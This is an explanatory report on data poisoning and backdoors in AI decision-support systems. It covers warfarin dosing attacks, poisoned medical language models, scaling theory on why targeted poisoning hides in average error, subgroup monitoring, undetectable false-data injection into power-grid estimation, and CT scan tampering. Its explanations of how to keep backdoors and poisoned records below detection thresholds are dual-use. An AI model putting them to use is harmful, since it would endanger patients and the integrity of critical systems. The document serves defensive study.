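# Data poisoning and its detection: why small manipulations of AI decision support are hard to find in very large data sets

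## What data poisoning is and where it enters a decision-support system

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data that an AI system learns from, or consults when it answers, in order to change its output. The attacker may add false records, change the content of genuine ones, or change only their labels, such as the diagnosis filed with an X-ray. In the most worrying form, the system works normally and gives wrong advice only in the cases the attacker chose.

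This report concerns attacks on decision-support systems, meaning software that ranks, predicts, summarises or recommends while a person or an institution makes the decision. Software that suggests drug doses is one example. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow margin between too little and too much. The models were linear regressions, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. The optimisation-based attack changed the suggested doses of three quarters of the patients by 93.49% on average, and for a tenth of those patients by 358.89%. The experiment used research data, and no patient took these doses.

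### Following a dose back to its sources

Suppose a doctor reads on a screen that a patient should take 5 mg of warfarin a day. The recommendation comes from a newer kind of system than the one in the experiment, in which a language model reads the patient's record, looks up guidelines and proposes a dose. That dose depends on several stores of data, and different people can write to each of them.

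The patient's own record, with weight, age and the latest blood test, is the entry point closest to the screen. A nurse, a laboratory or an intruder in the hospital network can alter it, and a false weight will make even a sound system recommend the wrong dose. Altering the case, reading or image that a finished system assesses is called input manipulation. It harms one patient and does not change the model.

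Poisoning can also enter through the model's supplier, because few hospitals would train their own model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who outsources training and receives finished parameters (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour). A dishonest supplier could add records to the training data, change the training procedure or set the parameters by hand. Customers who download a free model instead depend on whoever uploaded it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum of the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, describes attackers who publish doctored models under names almost identical to those of trusted ones.

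Many systems also search a store of documents when a user asks a question and pass the results to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For the dose system, the store might hold hospital guidelines, drug leaflets and perhaps pages from the open web. Anyone who can edit the guidelines can change the system's advice, and if the store includes pages from the open web, so can anyone with a website. The attack works without a training run and ends when somebody corrects the document, unless developers have meanwhile trained the model further on the false text, which, as Hershkovitz notes, puts the falsehood into the model itself.

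Poisoning can also enter earlier, through either of two bodies of training data. One is used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set, here perhaps some thousands of past cases with the doses that specialists prescribed. Hospital staff, contractors and paid annotators all handle this set, as do the people who rate the model's draft answers. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25–35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Much of that may be carelessness, but deliberate mislabelling would be hard to pick out among so many unreliable responses.

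Pretraining comes before fine-tuning and uses a very large, general corpus, which is the body of text or records a model is trained on. For language models, the corpus consists largely of web pages, so anyone who can publish a page or edit Wikipedia can try to get material into it. They don't need to know which hospital will use the model, and the hospital has no say over what went in.

The last route is through patient readings, which some systems keep learning from as they receive them. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a few devices could submit false measurements that then train a model for many patients. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the same exposure in any classifier retrained on data from daily use. A false reading can therefore do harm twice, first as input manipulation when the system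 assesses that patient, and later as poisoning when the reading is added to the training set.

At most of these points, the attacker does not have to break in. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) observed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that attackers usually cannot access an existing training database but may well be able to supply new data for it. Provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it, is therefore very important. A hospital can keep such a record for its own guidelines and past cases, but establishing one for a corpus of scraped web pages is much harder.

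### Spoiling a system and steering it

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two aims of poisoning attacks. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the system useless by causing errors indiscriminately, while in an integrity attack, the attacker tries to cause errors only in particular predictions. In both, the attacker looks for the records that will produce the largest error once the developer has trained on them, measured over all cases in an availability attack and over only the chosen cases in an integrity attack.

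The warfarin experiment was an availability attack that disturbed the doses of most patients, and a pharmacist could hardly miss errors on that scale. It is therefore misleading for Hershkovitz to present it as evidence of what "small, targeted changes" to medical data can do. Jagielski and colleagues expected their method to work on chosen cases too, but left testing this to later work.

An attacker who wants the system to stay in use has good reason to make it fail only on chosen cases, because buyers test a model before they rely on it. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, the customer keeps some cases out of training as a validation set and rejects any model whose accuracy on them falls below a target. They contrast their method with an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify one target class 99% of the time. Validation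 would probably have exposed that model before deployment. Once a system is in use, doctors follow its dose suggestions because earlier ones were sensible, so each correct answer makes them more likely to accept a wrong one later.

The most extreme case is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. In the dose system, the trigger could be an odd but harmless phrase in a referral letter, and the model would suggest double the proper dose whenever the phrase occurs. Test cases without the phrase would not reveal the backdoor. An integrity attack can also work without a trigger, by altering doses only for an existing group, such as very old patients with kidney disease.

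Researchers describe such attacks, and the attempts to find them, with a handful of measures. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on 10,000 past cases, of which 20 are poisoned, and first runs a detector over them. The detector flags 115 cases, and 15 of these are poisoned. (The figures are invented.)

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | Number of poisoned records | 20 |
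| Poison rate | Their share of the data set | 0.2% |
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of poisoned records that the detector flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean records that the detector flags | 100 of 9,980, or about 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged records that are in fact poisoned | 15 of 115, or about 13% |
| Attack success rate | Share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted | 90%, if 180 of 200 test patients with the trigger get the attacker's dose |

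A detector of this sort is a data-level defence, which filters or rewrites the data before training. It may be a statistical test or an LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate or flag records. A model audit instead examines the trained model, by questioning it or reading its internal states. Both may face adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### Other ways to get a wrong dose

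Input manipulation and poisoning can look identical from outside. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish them by the access an attacker needs. Input manipulation requires only the input to a finished system, while poisoning requires a way into the training data. Road-sign experiments have caused much confusion between the two. Gu and colleagues trained a network to misread any stop sign that carried a particular sticker, and they distinguished this from another team's experiment, in which specially patterned stickers fooled an unpoisoned network. Hershkovitz uses the second kind of experiment to illustrate latent poisoning, although it involves no poisoning. The distinction matters in practice because searching the training data will never reveal the cause of an input manipulation.

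Prompt injection is closer to poisoning. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes the indirect form, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, image or other content that an AI system will retrieve or process. In one demonstration, this method made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. A guideline that gives a false maximum dose for warfarin is poisoned data, while one with a hidden instruction to ignore the patient's kidney function is a prompt injection. The two overlap when the attacker works through a document that the system consults, and some definitions avoid this overlap by limiting poisoning to training data. The wider definition is better suited to systems with retrieval, because the doctor gets the wrong dose either way.

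Errors can occur without an attacker. A clerk may type 50 instead of 5, or the model may confidently state a dose that has no basis, which researchers call hallucination. Li and colleagues trace hallucination to causes such as noisy or biased data and treat it mainly as a matter of reliability. Bias is a systematic error. If the past cases include few patients of a certain ancestry, the suggested doses for such patients may be consistently too high or too low even though no one tampered with the data. An attacker can produce the same bias on purpose. A planted record and a typing mistake may be identical, so detecting a wrong record is not enough to establish that an attack occurred.

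### From spam filters to web-scale language models

The first targets were spam filters. Gu and colleagues recount that attackers either wrote messages that slipped past the filter or manipulated its training data so that it would block legitimate mail. Researchers then turned to systems that detect network intrusions.

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues tested data poisoning on the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, as far as possible from the nearest ones. Those nearest examples largely determine where the boundary runs, so one record in the wrong place can shift it. The researchers trained classifiers on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, then used an algorithm to search for one additional image that would do great damage. In the runs they show, that image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed the attacker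 knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case. The training set was also so small that the added image made up about 1% of it, whereas 1% of a billion-document corpus would be ten million documents.

*BadNets* extended backdoor attacks to image recognition five years later. One of the triggers was a yellow Post-it note, and the poisoned sign detector lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images. When the researchers retrained a backdoored network to read Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived and reduced accuracy by 25% on average on images containing the trigger. Their attacker controlled the entire training process and so had far more control than someone who can only slip records into a data set.

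Strangers can now contribute training data, because developers pretrain language models on text from across the internet and curate it only partially. An attacker may also need very little poisoned data. Hershkovitz cites 2025 experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Why governments and armed forces take an interest

The INSS primer, which Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported, argues that dependence on public models creates a security risk. Defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune these models, so an adversary can influence a classified system without entering a classified network. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is also adopting commercial language models, through a platform called GenAI.mil. Hershkovitz adds that a trigger may occur only in wartime, such as a marking on enemy vehicles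 or a pattern of radio interference, so peacetime testing never sets it off. Suspicion alone also does harm, since commanders who doubt their tools will slow down or stop using them.

Armed forces use decision-support software to help identify targets, assess intelligence, and allocate supplies and maintenance. Civil authorities use similar software to screen visa applicants, pay benefits, rank emergency calls, and spot disease outbreaks. Grid operators use it to forecast demand, and banks use it to score credit and look for fraud.

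Hershkovitz puts states and their proxies first among possible attackers because they are patient and want deniability. Insiders have the most direct access, whether they act from grievance or for a foreign service. Criminals might want a fraud detector to overlook their transactions, and a company might want a rival's product to fail. The list also includes amateurs with few resources and activists, including artists who use a tool called Nightshade to spoil images that AI developers copy without permission.

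This is mostly a list of who could poison data. Of the four cases that the primer features, two are researchers' demonstrations: the warfarin study and a 2023 project on web-scale data sets. The third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Within 16 hours of its launch in 2016, it was repeating racist abuse they had fed it, so the attack was obvious. The fourth is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which shows that somebody has put material where developers are likely to collect it. AI chatbots have also cited the sites, according to ExecutiveGov, but those citations could have come from live web searches rather than training. Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and elsewhere describes such attacks on deployed language models as "largely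 theoretical". The two statements are consistent only if planting the material counts as poisoning before anyone has measured an effect on a model.

The shortage of confirmed cases is hard to interpret, because a successful selective attack would leave few signs. Much therefore depends on how likely discovery is, and on whether more data helps attackers or defenders. Poisoned records are easier to hide in a larger corpus, which also takes more work to inspect. But a larger corpus gives a detector more examples of ordinary records, and developers can use AI screeners to read far more than human staff could. Adding clean documents weakens an attack if the damage depends on the poison rate, but if it depends on the poison count, the attack stays just as strong and defenders have more to read.

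## How a few altered training records change particular decisions

An attacker can supply records but does not train the model. The effect of those records depends on how the developer's training procedure weighs them against all the others, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to work backwards from the model that training will produce. Jagielski and colleagues write this as two nested optimisation problems.

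The inner problem belongs to the developer. Training searches for the parameters that minimise a loss, a number expressing how far the model's predictions lie from the recorded answers. In regression this is usually the mean squared error: the gap between predicted and recorded dose, squared for each patient and then averaged. The outer problem belongs to the attacker, who chooses records so that the model with the smallest loss errs where the attacker wants it to. Let D stand for the genuine records, P for the poisoned ones and θ for the parameters:

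- The developer finds θ*(P), the θ that minimises the training loss L(D ∪ P, θ).
- The attacker chooses P, up to a fixed number of records, to maximise the damage W(θ*(P)).

The attacker calculates W on clean cases because the aim is to harm real patients, not to fit the forged ones. W covers all cases in an availability attack but only the chosen ones in an integrity attack. In an integrity attack, an attacker who wants to stay hidden also requires predictions for everyone else to stay the same.

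Solving the problem exactly is hard because the model must be retrained for every candidate set of records, so researchers approximate. They start with a set of poisoned records, calculate which small change would raise W after retraining, make that change, and repeat until W stops rising. Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacked the developer's training data and had only a substitute data set of the same kind. On the warfarin data, records designed on the substitute produced 1.09 times the error of records designed on the real training set in one type of linear model, and 1.30 times in another. The results varied more for house prices, where records designed on the substitute produced only about half the error in one model.

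### A subgroup of 400 patients

An invented example shows how the two problems interact. A hospital has records of 10,000 patients who need 10 mg of a drug on average, with a variance of 4 (so most need between 6 and 14 mg). Of these patients, 400 belong to a recognisable subgroup, say very old patients with kidney disease, and they also need 10 mg on average. An attacker adds 100 forged records of patients in this subgroup, each with a dose of 15 mg.

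The model that minimises squared error recommends the average dose among records with the same inputs. For the subgroup, that average was 10 mg. Adding 100 poisoned records at 15 mg to the 400 real ones raises it to (400 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 500 = 11 mg, so the recommended dose is 10% too high for every real patient in the subgroup. The average over the whole file rises only from 10 to 10.05 mg. Mean squared error over all 10,000 real patients rises by 0.04, because the recommended dose shifts by 1 mg for 4% of them. This is a 1% increase relative to the natural variance of 4.

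The forged records make up about 1% of the file but 20% of the subgroup, and their share of the subgroup determines the dose. The attacker would need 2,500 forged records of 15 mg, instead of 100, to raise the recommended dose to 11 mg for all 10,000 patients. For a subgroup of 40 patients, the attacker would need only 10, and the overall error would rise by a tenth of one percent. An attacker with a narrower target therefore needs fewer records and changes the average less.

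Each forged dose is also one that a real patient could need. If doses follow a bell curve, about 60 of the 10,000 real patients need 15 mg or more. A clerk who checks each record against the permitted range would pass all the forged ones. But a hundred such doses in one subgroup of 500 would look odd to somebody who examined that subgroup, and statistical filters try to find such clusters automatically.

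The example assumes that the model can treat the subgroup separately. A simple linear model with one weight for age and one for kidney function cannot. The forged records would shift both weights, which would also change the doses of many old patients with healthy kidneys and many younger ones with kidney disease. Doses in the chosen subgroup would change less, and the errors outside it would make the manipulation easier to notice. More flexible models, including the neural networks behind language models, can learn an exception for a narrow combination of features. This makes them more accurate for unusual patients but also easier to corrupt selectively.

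To detect the rise of 0.04 by testing the model on new patients, the hospital would need about 80,000 of them, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. Squared error varies so much from patient to patient that a smaller sample would not bring the rise to two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Fewer than 2,000 patients would be enough if the hospital also ran a clean model on them and compared the two models' errors case by case. But this requires a model the hospital already knows to be clean, which it could simply use in place of the poisoned model.

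### Why average error rises so slowly

The small change in the average is not peculiar to this example. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove a general result for models with a smooth loss. If ε is the poison rate, θ₀ the parameters of the clean model and θ the parameters after poisoning, then for small ε:

- The parameters shift by θ − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g.
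- The average error on clean data rises by about ½ ε² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g.

Here g is the difference between the directions in which poisoned and clean records would move the parameters, H is the curvature of the training loss around its minimum, and G is the curvature of the error on clean test data. For detection, the important difference is that the first line contains ε and the second contains ε².

Training on clean data leaves the model's parameters where its average error is at a minimum. A small change to the parameters therefore hardly changes that average, and a change half as large has a quarter of the effect. The theorem concerns the average, but a consequence for single decisions follows from it. One patient's advised dose is not at a minimum with respect to the parameters, so it moves up or down in proportion to their shift, and thus in proportion to the poison rate.

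The invented hospital shows the same pattern when the number of forged records varies:

| Forged records | Rise in the subgroup's dose | Rise in mean squared error over all patients |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 mg | 0.003 (0.1%) |
| 50 | 0.56 mg | 0.012 (0.3%) |
| 100 | 1.00 mg | 0.040 (1.0%) |
| 200 | 1.67 mg | 0.111 (2.8%) |

An attacker who forges 25 records instead of 100 keeps more than a quarter of the effect on the dose, while the rise in overall error shrinks to less than a tenth of what it was. An attacker who accepts a small bias therefore gains far more in concealment than they lose in effect.

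H also matters, because the formula divides by it. When many clean records constrain a parameter, the loss curves sharply and poison moves the parameter little. The same amount of poison moves a parameter much further if few clean records bear on it, because the loss is then nearly flat. These weakly constrained parameters determine the advice on rare diseases and unusual drug combinations, which doctors are also least able to check against experience.

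#### What language models did instead

The square law holds only if the loss is smooth, clean data determine every parameter, and the clean model lies at the minimum of the error that the tester measures. Halder and colleagues had a practical reason to examine these conditions, because their own language models did not follow the law.

They pretrained models of between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text, mixing in various proportions of poisoned sequences whose answers were either random characters or unexpected French. For every poisoned model, they trained a clean one of the same design on a matching schedule and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. The relative increase followed a power law, C × εᵃ, with an exponent a that differed from 2, was generally not a whole number, and changed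 with the size of the model and as training went on.

Their explanation starts from the uneven curvature of the loss. Training quickly settles the steep directions in parameter space, but some directions are so flat that it has barely begun to settle them when it stops. The researchers propose that flatness has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely flat directions are rare but not negligible, so longer training always reaches some that are flatter still. As training time T increases, what the model has yet to learn from clean data shrinks as T to the power −β. The accumulated effect of the poison grows as T to the power γ, because small amounts of poison have the most effect in flat directions. If training ends roughly where the two effects balance, the average error rises as ε to the power 2β/(β + γ). They assume that β is larger than γ, so the exponent is between 1 and 2.

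The researchers observed the departure from the square law, but they call their explanation of it a modelling hypothesis and acknowledge that several of its assumptions lack experimental support. They measured the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters and found the heavy tail they expected, which is encouraging but leaves the rest of the explanation untested. Smaller models also behaved differently from larger ones, which the researchers explain with a second mechanism, a mismatch between the training optimum and the test optimum.

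If the exponent is below 2, average error is a somewhat better sign of poisoning than the square law implies. Reducing the poison rate from 1% to 0.01% would cut the average damage by a factor of 10,000 under the square law but by only 1,000 with an exponent of 1.5. However, the researchers could see the increase because they had trained a clean counterpart for each model, which no buyer of a finished model has. They also studied overall quality at poison rates higher than those typical of targeted attacks, and they warn that the law may not extend to very small rates.

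Another part of their theory applies more directly to rare cases. In a simplified regression problem that they solve exactly, the outcome depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. A little poison reaches every parameter when clean data is ample, but the clean records dilute its effect. When clean data is scarce, most parameters are unaffected, but a single poisoned record can dominate any parameter it reaches. In that case, the poison rate determines how many parameters are wrong but has little influence on the size of each error.

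### Warfarin, and a caution about the headline figures

For the warfarin study, Jagielski and colleagues used a public data set of 5,700 patients that recorded demographics, genetic markers that affect sensitivity to the drug, and other medication. They drew 1,400 records from it and varied the poison rate between 4% and 20%. The well-known results come from the 20% rate, at which one training record in five was poisoned.

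The changes in dose that the paper reports, such as 93% for three quarters of the patients, are more naturally read as minimums than as averages. The paper's summary presents them as averages, but the table behind them lists quantiles. In the same linear model, half of the patients had their dose changed by at least 139%. At a poison rate of 8%, half still had a change of at least 75%. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week.

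The experiment provides little evidence about concealment, because its W was the average error. The study also ran experiments on loans and house prices, and in the most extreme of all its experiments, mean squared error rose to 155.7 times that of the clean model. The study's lasting contributions to the question of hidden attacks are the nested formulation and the finding that attackers do not need the real training data.

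A later paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), also studied warfarin dosing, with a poison rate of only 2%. It measured harm by the number of patients for whom the model predicted an acceptable dose. The attack lowered that number, though a defence that trims suspicious records reduced the loss. Counting acceptable doses is better than using squared error because it shows when doses become unsafe. Squared error can give the same total for one dangerous overdose as for many trivial deviations.

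### Medical language models that kept their exam results

Experiments on language models come closer to the situation of a buyer who sees only good test scores. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used notes on real hospital patients to generate two sets of answers, one sensible and one harmful. The harmful answers discouraged vaccination, proposed dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. The researchers fine-tuned several models on each set and compared the models' advice on patient notes.

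| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
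| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The poisoned models behaved much the same on a second collection of patient summaries that was not used in the fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o did no better than the older GPT-4, though all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Yang and colleagues then tested the GPT-4o versions on three standard sets of medical questions, drawn from clinical cases and the research literature. They describe the scores of clean and poisoned models as similar, which is true of most of the nine comparisons. The model poisoned to order unnecessary tests even scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three sets. But the model poisoned on drug advice scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart, and the model poisoned on vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, against 73.6%.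 Both gaps exceed three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

A buyer would still have had trouble detecting the poisoning from benchmark scores. The model with poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, and the clean model fine-tuned for test recommendations scored almost the same, 61.6%. Without a clean version of the same model for comparison, a score of 61.2% looks like ordinary variation between models. The invented hospital had the same problem, which the language-model experiments avoided by training matched pairs of clean and poisoned models.

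The study is good evidence that benchmark scores can survive poisoning, but the attack is less alarming than the table suggests for two reasons. First, it required a large share of poisoned examples. The models in the benchmark comparison were trained only on poisoned examples. In the tests that varied the mixture, harmful advice increased steadily with the poisoned share, levelling off for CT scans and X-rays only at about 75%. Second, questions about the attacked decisions would have exposed the attack. Anyone who asked the poisoned GPT-4o ten questions about vaccinations would have seen that it advised against most of them. The benchmark scores did not reveal the change because the benchmarks hardly tested those decisions.

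Other laboratory studies report success with much less poisoned data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* collects several and gives attack success rates of 70–95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images, for image-recognition networks of the kind used in radiology and pathology. Many of these experiments used standard collections of everyday pictures instead of medical scans, so they show what such networks can learn from a few hundred images, but not how reliably the attack would work in a hospital.

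### Why a backdoor is harder still to notice

In the subgroup attack, every real patient in the subgroup gets the wrong dose. A backdoor is harder to detect because it changes the dose only when a trigger is present. Suppose the trigger is the odd phrase in a referral letter mentioned earlier, and that each of the attacker's 100 records pairs it with a dose of 20 mg, while no genuine letter contains it. A sufficiently flexible model can fit both the genuine and the forged records by giving the phrase a separate weight that adds 10 mg. Patients in every subgroup then still get 10 mg if their letters lack the phrase, and the error on clean patients does not rise.

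The effect on triggered patients is also much stronger. In the subgroup, 400 genuine records diluted the 100 forged ones, so a forged dose of 15 mg raised the advised dose by only 1 mg. No genuine record contains the phrase, so nothing dilutes the forged records and the model advises the full 20 mg. In principle, far fewer forged records would have the same effect. The square law does not cover this case because it assumes that clean data determine every parameter, and here they leave the weight of the phrase undetermined. In practice, developers limit the effect of very rare features by penalising large weights or stopping training early, so a handful of records may not be enough.

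In practice, a backdoor also affects how a model handles ordinary inputs. The sign detector of Gu and colleagues lost a little accuracy on ordinary images. In the experiments of Halder and colleagues, the models became worse at predicting ordinary text without a trigger, even though every poisoned sequence contained one. When a careful attacker poisons only a small share of the data, these side effects may be too small to measure without a comparable model trained on clean data.

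A larger test set does not help unless it contains the trigger. If the phrase occurs by accident in one letter out of 100,000, a test on 10,000 letters has a 90% chance of not containing it. Even if the phrase turns up once, the tester sees a single wrong dose among thousands of correct ones and will probably attribute it to ordinary error. Making the trigger rarer lowers the risk of detection, but somebody then has to get it into the right patient's letter at the right time. An attacker can avoid that problem by choosing a condition that will arise on its own, like the wartime triggers that Hershkovitz describes.

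### Monitoring subgroups and outcomes

Testing each subgroup separately can reveal damage that the average conceals. In the invented hospital, the subgroup's advice is off by 1 mg and individual needs vary by about 2 mg, so 16 patients from the subgroup are enough for the error to reach two standard errors. A random sample of 400 patients would contain about that many, whereas detecting the problem from overall error required 80,000 patients.

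But the hospital does not know which subgroup to examine. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 760 subgroups defined by a pair of them, and at a threshold of two standard errors roughly 38 would raise a false alarm. A threshold of four standard errors would nearly eliminate these, but it would require about 64 patients from the affected subgroup, or 1,600 in the sample, which is still feasible. The test becomes impractical for rarer groups. If the attacker's target makes up one patient in a thousand, it needs 64,000 patients. Hershkovitz similarly notes that audits of finished models are expensive and may still miss small, well-placed distortions.

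Subgroup tests also need correct answers to compare the model's advice against. Developers usually set aside part of their collected data as test cases. If the forged records were already in that data, the test cases contain them too. A fifth of the subgroup's test records would show 15 mg, their average would be 11 mg, and the model's advice of 11 mg would look correct. The test is informative only if its cases come from a source the attacker could not reach, such as an older archive or a fresh assessment by specialists.

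Some monitoring does not require knowing the correct answers. A hospital that counted how often its system recommended vaccination would have noticed a drop from 99.5% to 20.4% within days. Tracking the average recommended dose in the same way would not reveal the forged doses, which raise that average for real patients from 10 to 10.04 mg.

Patient outcomes are evidence independent of the training data. Doctors check warfarin treatment with a blood test, the INR, which measures how long blood takes to clot and should be between 2 and 3 for most patients. If the system advises doses that are too high for some group, that group's INR values will tend to be too high as well. A hospital could therefore record INR results alongside the system's advice. It would also need to record when doctors overrode that advice, because a doctor who corrects a bad dose prevents the abnormal INR that would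 have revealed it.

For many other decisions the outcome is late, ambiguous or missing. A patient who was talked out of a vaccine may fall ill years later or never. An unnecessary scan usually does no visible harm. A visa officer who follows advice to refuse an applicant never learns how that applicant would have behaved. Even when outcomes are known, an excess of bad ones in some group does not establish the cause, since a change in the patient population or an unintentional bias in the old records can produce the same pattern. A backdoor produces no outcome data until its trigger is used, and the attacker may need it to work only once.

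## How altered inputs mislead a system that was trained on clean data

Even if a hospital could prove that its training data was clean, its AI system would still depend on the blood tests, scans and guidelines it uses for each patient. If an attacker alters any of these, a sound model can reach a wrong result, and examining the model will not reveal the cause.

An obvious precaution is to compare the inputs with one another, because a false reading often contradicts a true one. Electricity grid operators have relied on such checks for decades, and the exact conditions under which the checks fail can be worked out mathematically.

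### Meter readings that agree with one another

A power grid's control centre cannot measure everything its staff need to know, so software calculates the condition of the whole grid from meter readings, such as the power flowing along a line. Engineers call this state estimation. Staff use the result to judge what would happen if a generator failed, and whether to raise output elsewhere. Because meters drift and break, the software also checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker who knows the layout of the grid can introduce an error of any size that this check will not detect.

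Their proof uses a common linear approximation of a power grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x the list of n unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e the measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and engineers derive it from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally more meters than unknowns, so no state fits every reading perfectly. The software chooses the estimate that minimizes the weighted sum of squared mismatches, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives accurate meters more weight. It then calculates the size of the remaining mismatch, or residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold τ.

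The attack takes a few lines of algebra:

- The attacker chooses an error c and adds a = Hc to the readings.
- The altered readings are z + Hc = H(x + c) + e, which is what honest meters would have reported if the true state had been x + c.
- The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, because the formula for x̂ turns Hc into c.
- The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before.

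If the original readings passed the check, the altered ones pass too, however large c is. A stricter threshold does not help, because any threshold that rejects the altered readings also rejects the original ones.

Three equally accurate meters measuring the same quantity are enough to show the effect. Suppose they read 100, 101 and 99, each with a typical error of 1. A threshold of about 2.4 would then give a false alarm in 5% of cases.

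| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Raises one meter by 10 | 110, 101, 99 | 103.3 | 8.3 |
| Raises all three by 10 | 110, 111, 109 | 110 | 1.4 |
| Raises two, cannot reach the third | 110, 111, 99 | 106.7 | 9.4 |

Altering one of the three meters shifts the estimate by only a third of the false amount and triggers the alarm, while altering all three shifts it by the full amount without any detectable sign.

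In a real grid, an attacker can succeed by altering only some of the meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test network with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, and in most cases altering 10 meters was enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. Each reading depends on only a few nearby quantities, so false readings for one place have to be consistent only with the meters around it. The other 1,112 meters measure other quantities and do not contradict the false readings. A large number of readings therefore protects an estimate only if several of them depend on the same quantity and the attacker cannot alter them all.

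This suggests the main defence, which is to protect some meters from the attacker. The attack cannot change a protected meter's reading, so the corresponding entry of Hc must be zero, which puts one condition on c. If the operator protects n well-chosen meters, one for each unknown, only c = 0 meets every condition, and no undetectable attack is possible. With fewer than n protected, an undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls all the other meters. In the small example n is 1, so protecting a single meter is enough to expose the fraud.

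Once the manipulation is exposed, the operator still has to know which meter to trust in order to correct it. In the last row of the table, the only true reading is the furthest from the estimate. An older cleaning procedure removes the reading with the largest mismatch and runs the check again, so here it would delete the true reading and accept the two false ones. For other sources of independent evidence, Liu and colleagues cite work that adds phasor measurement units, a newer type of instrument, and a proposal to compare the estimate with what the operator expected beforehand. This comparison can catch a sudden jump but is less likely to catch a false state that would be normal for the time of day.

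The attack is also hard to carry out. The layout of a grid changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. Real grids are not linear, so forged readings fit less well in large grids. Experienced operators may also notice a problem. The published results come from simulations.

This estimator's matrix comes from physics and the wiring plan, not from training on past examples, so the attack is not an attack on machine learning. The lesson still applies to trained systems because the proof depends on what the check compares. A test of whether inputs agree with one another will accept any false set that would be genuine in some other possible situation. A doubled body weight on its own would conflict with a patient's height and earlier weighings, but an intruder who changes those as well creates a consistent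 record of a heavier patient. A learned model offers no exact formula for consistency, so the intruder is less certain to succeed, but the hospital has no exact formula to check against either.

### Scans that deceive the reader and the software

Images are harder to cross-check, since a patient often has only one recent scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when someone alters a scan on its way from the scanner to the radiologist. They trained one neural network to fill a small region of a lung scan with a plausible tumour, and another to fill it with healthy tissue. Both networks use the surrounding anatomy to fill the region, so the forged part blends in with the rest of the scan, which is unaltered.

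The researchers added tumours to 30 scans, removed every tumour from another 30, and left 20 alone. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed these 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more. They also ran the scans through a screening program that had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

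| Share of altered scans misdiagnosed | Radiologists, before the warning | Radiologists, after the warning | Screening software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99% | 60% | 100% |
| Tumour removed | 94% | 87% | 100% |

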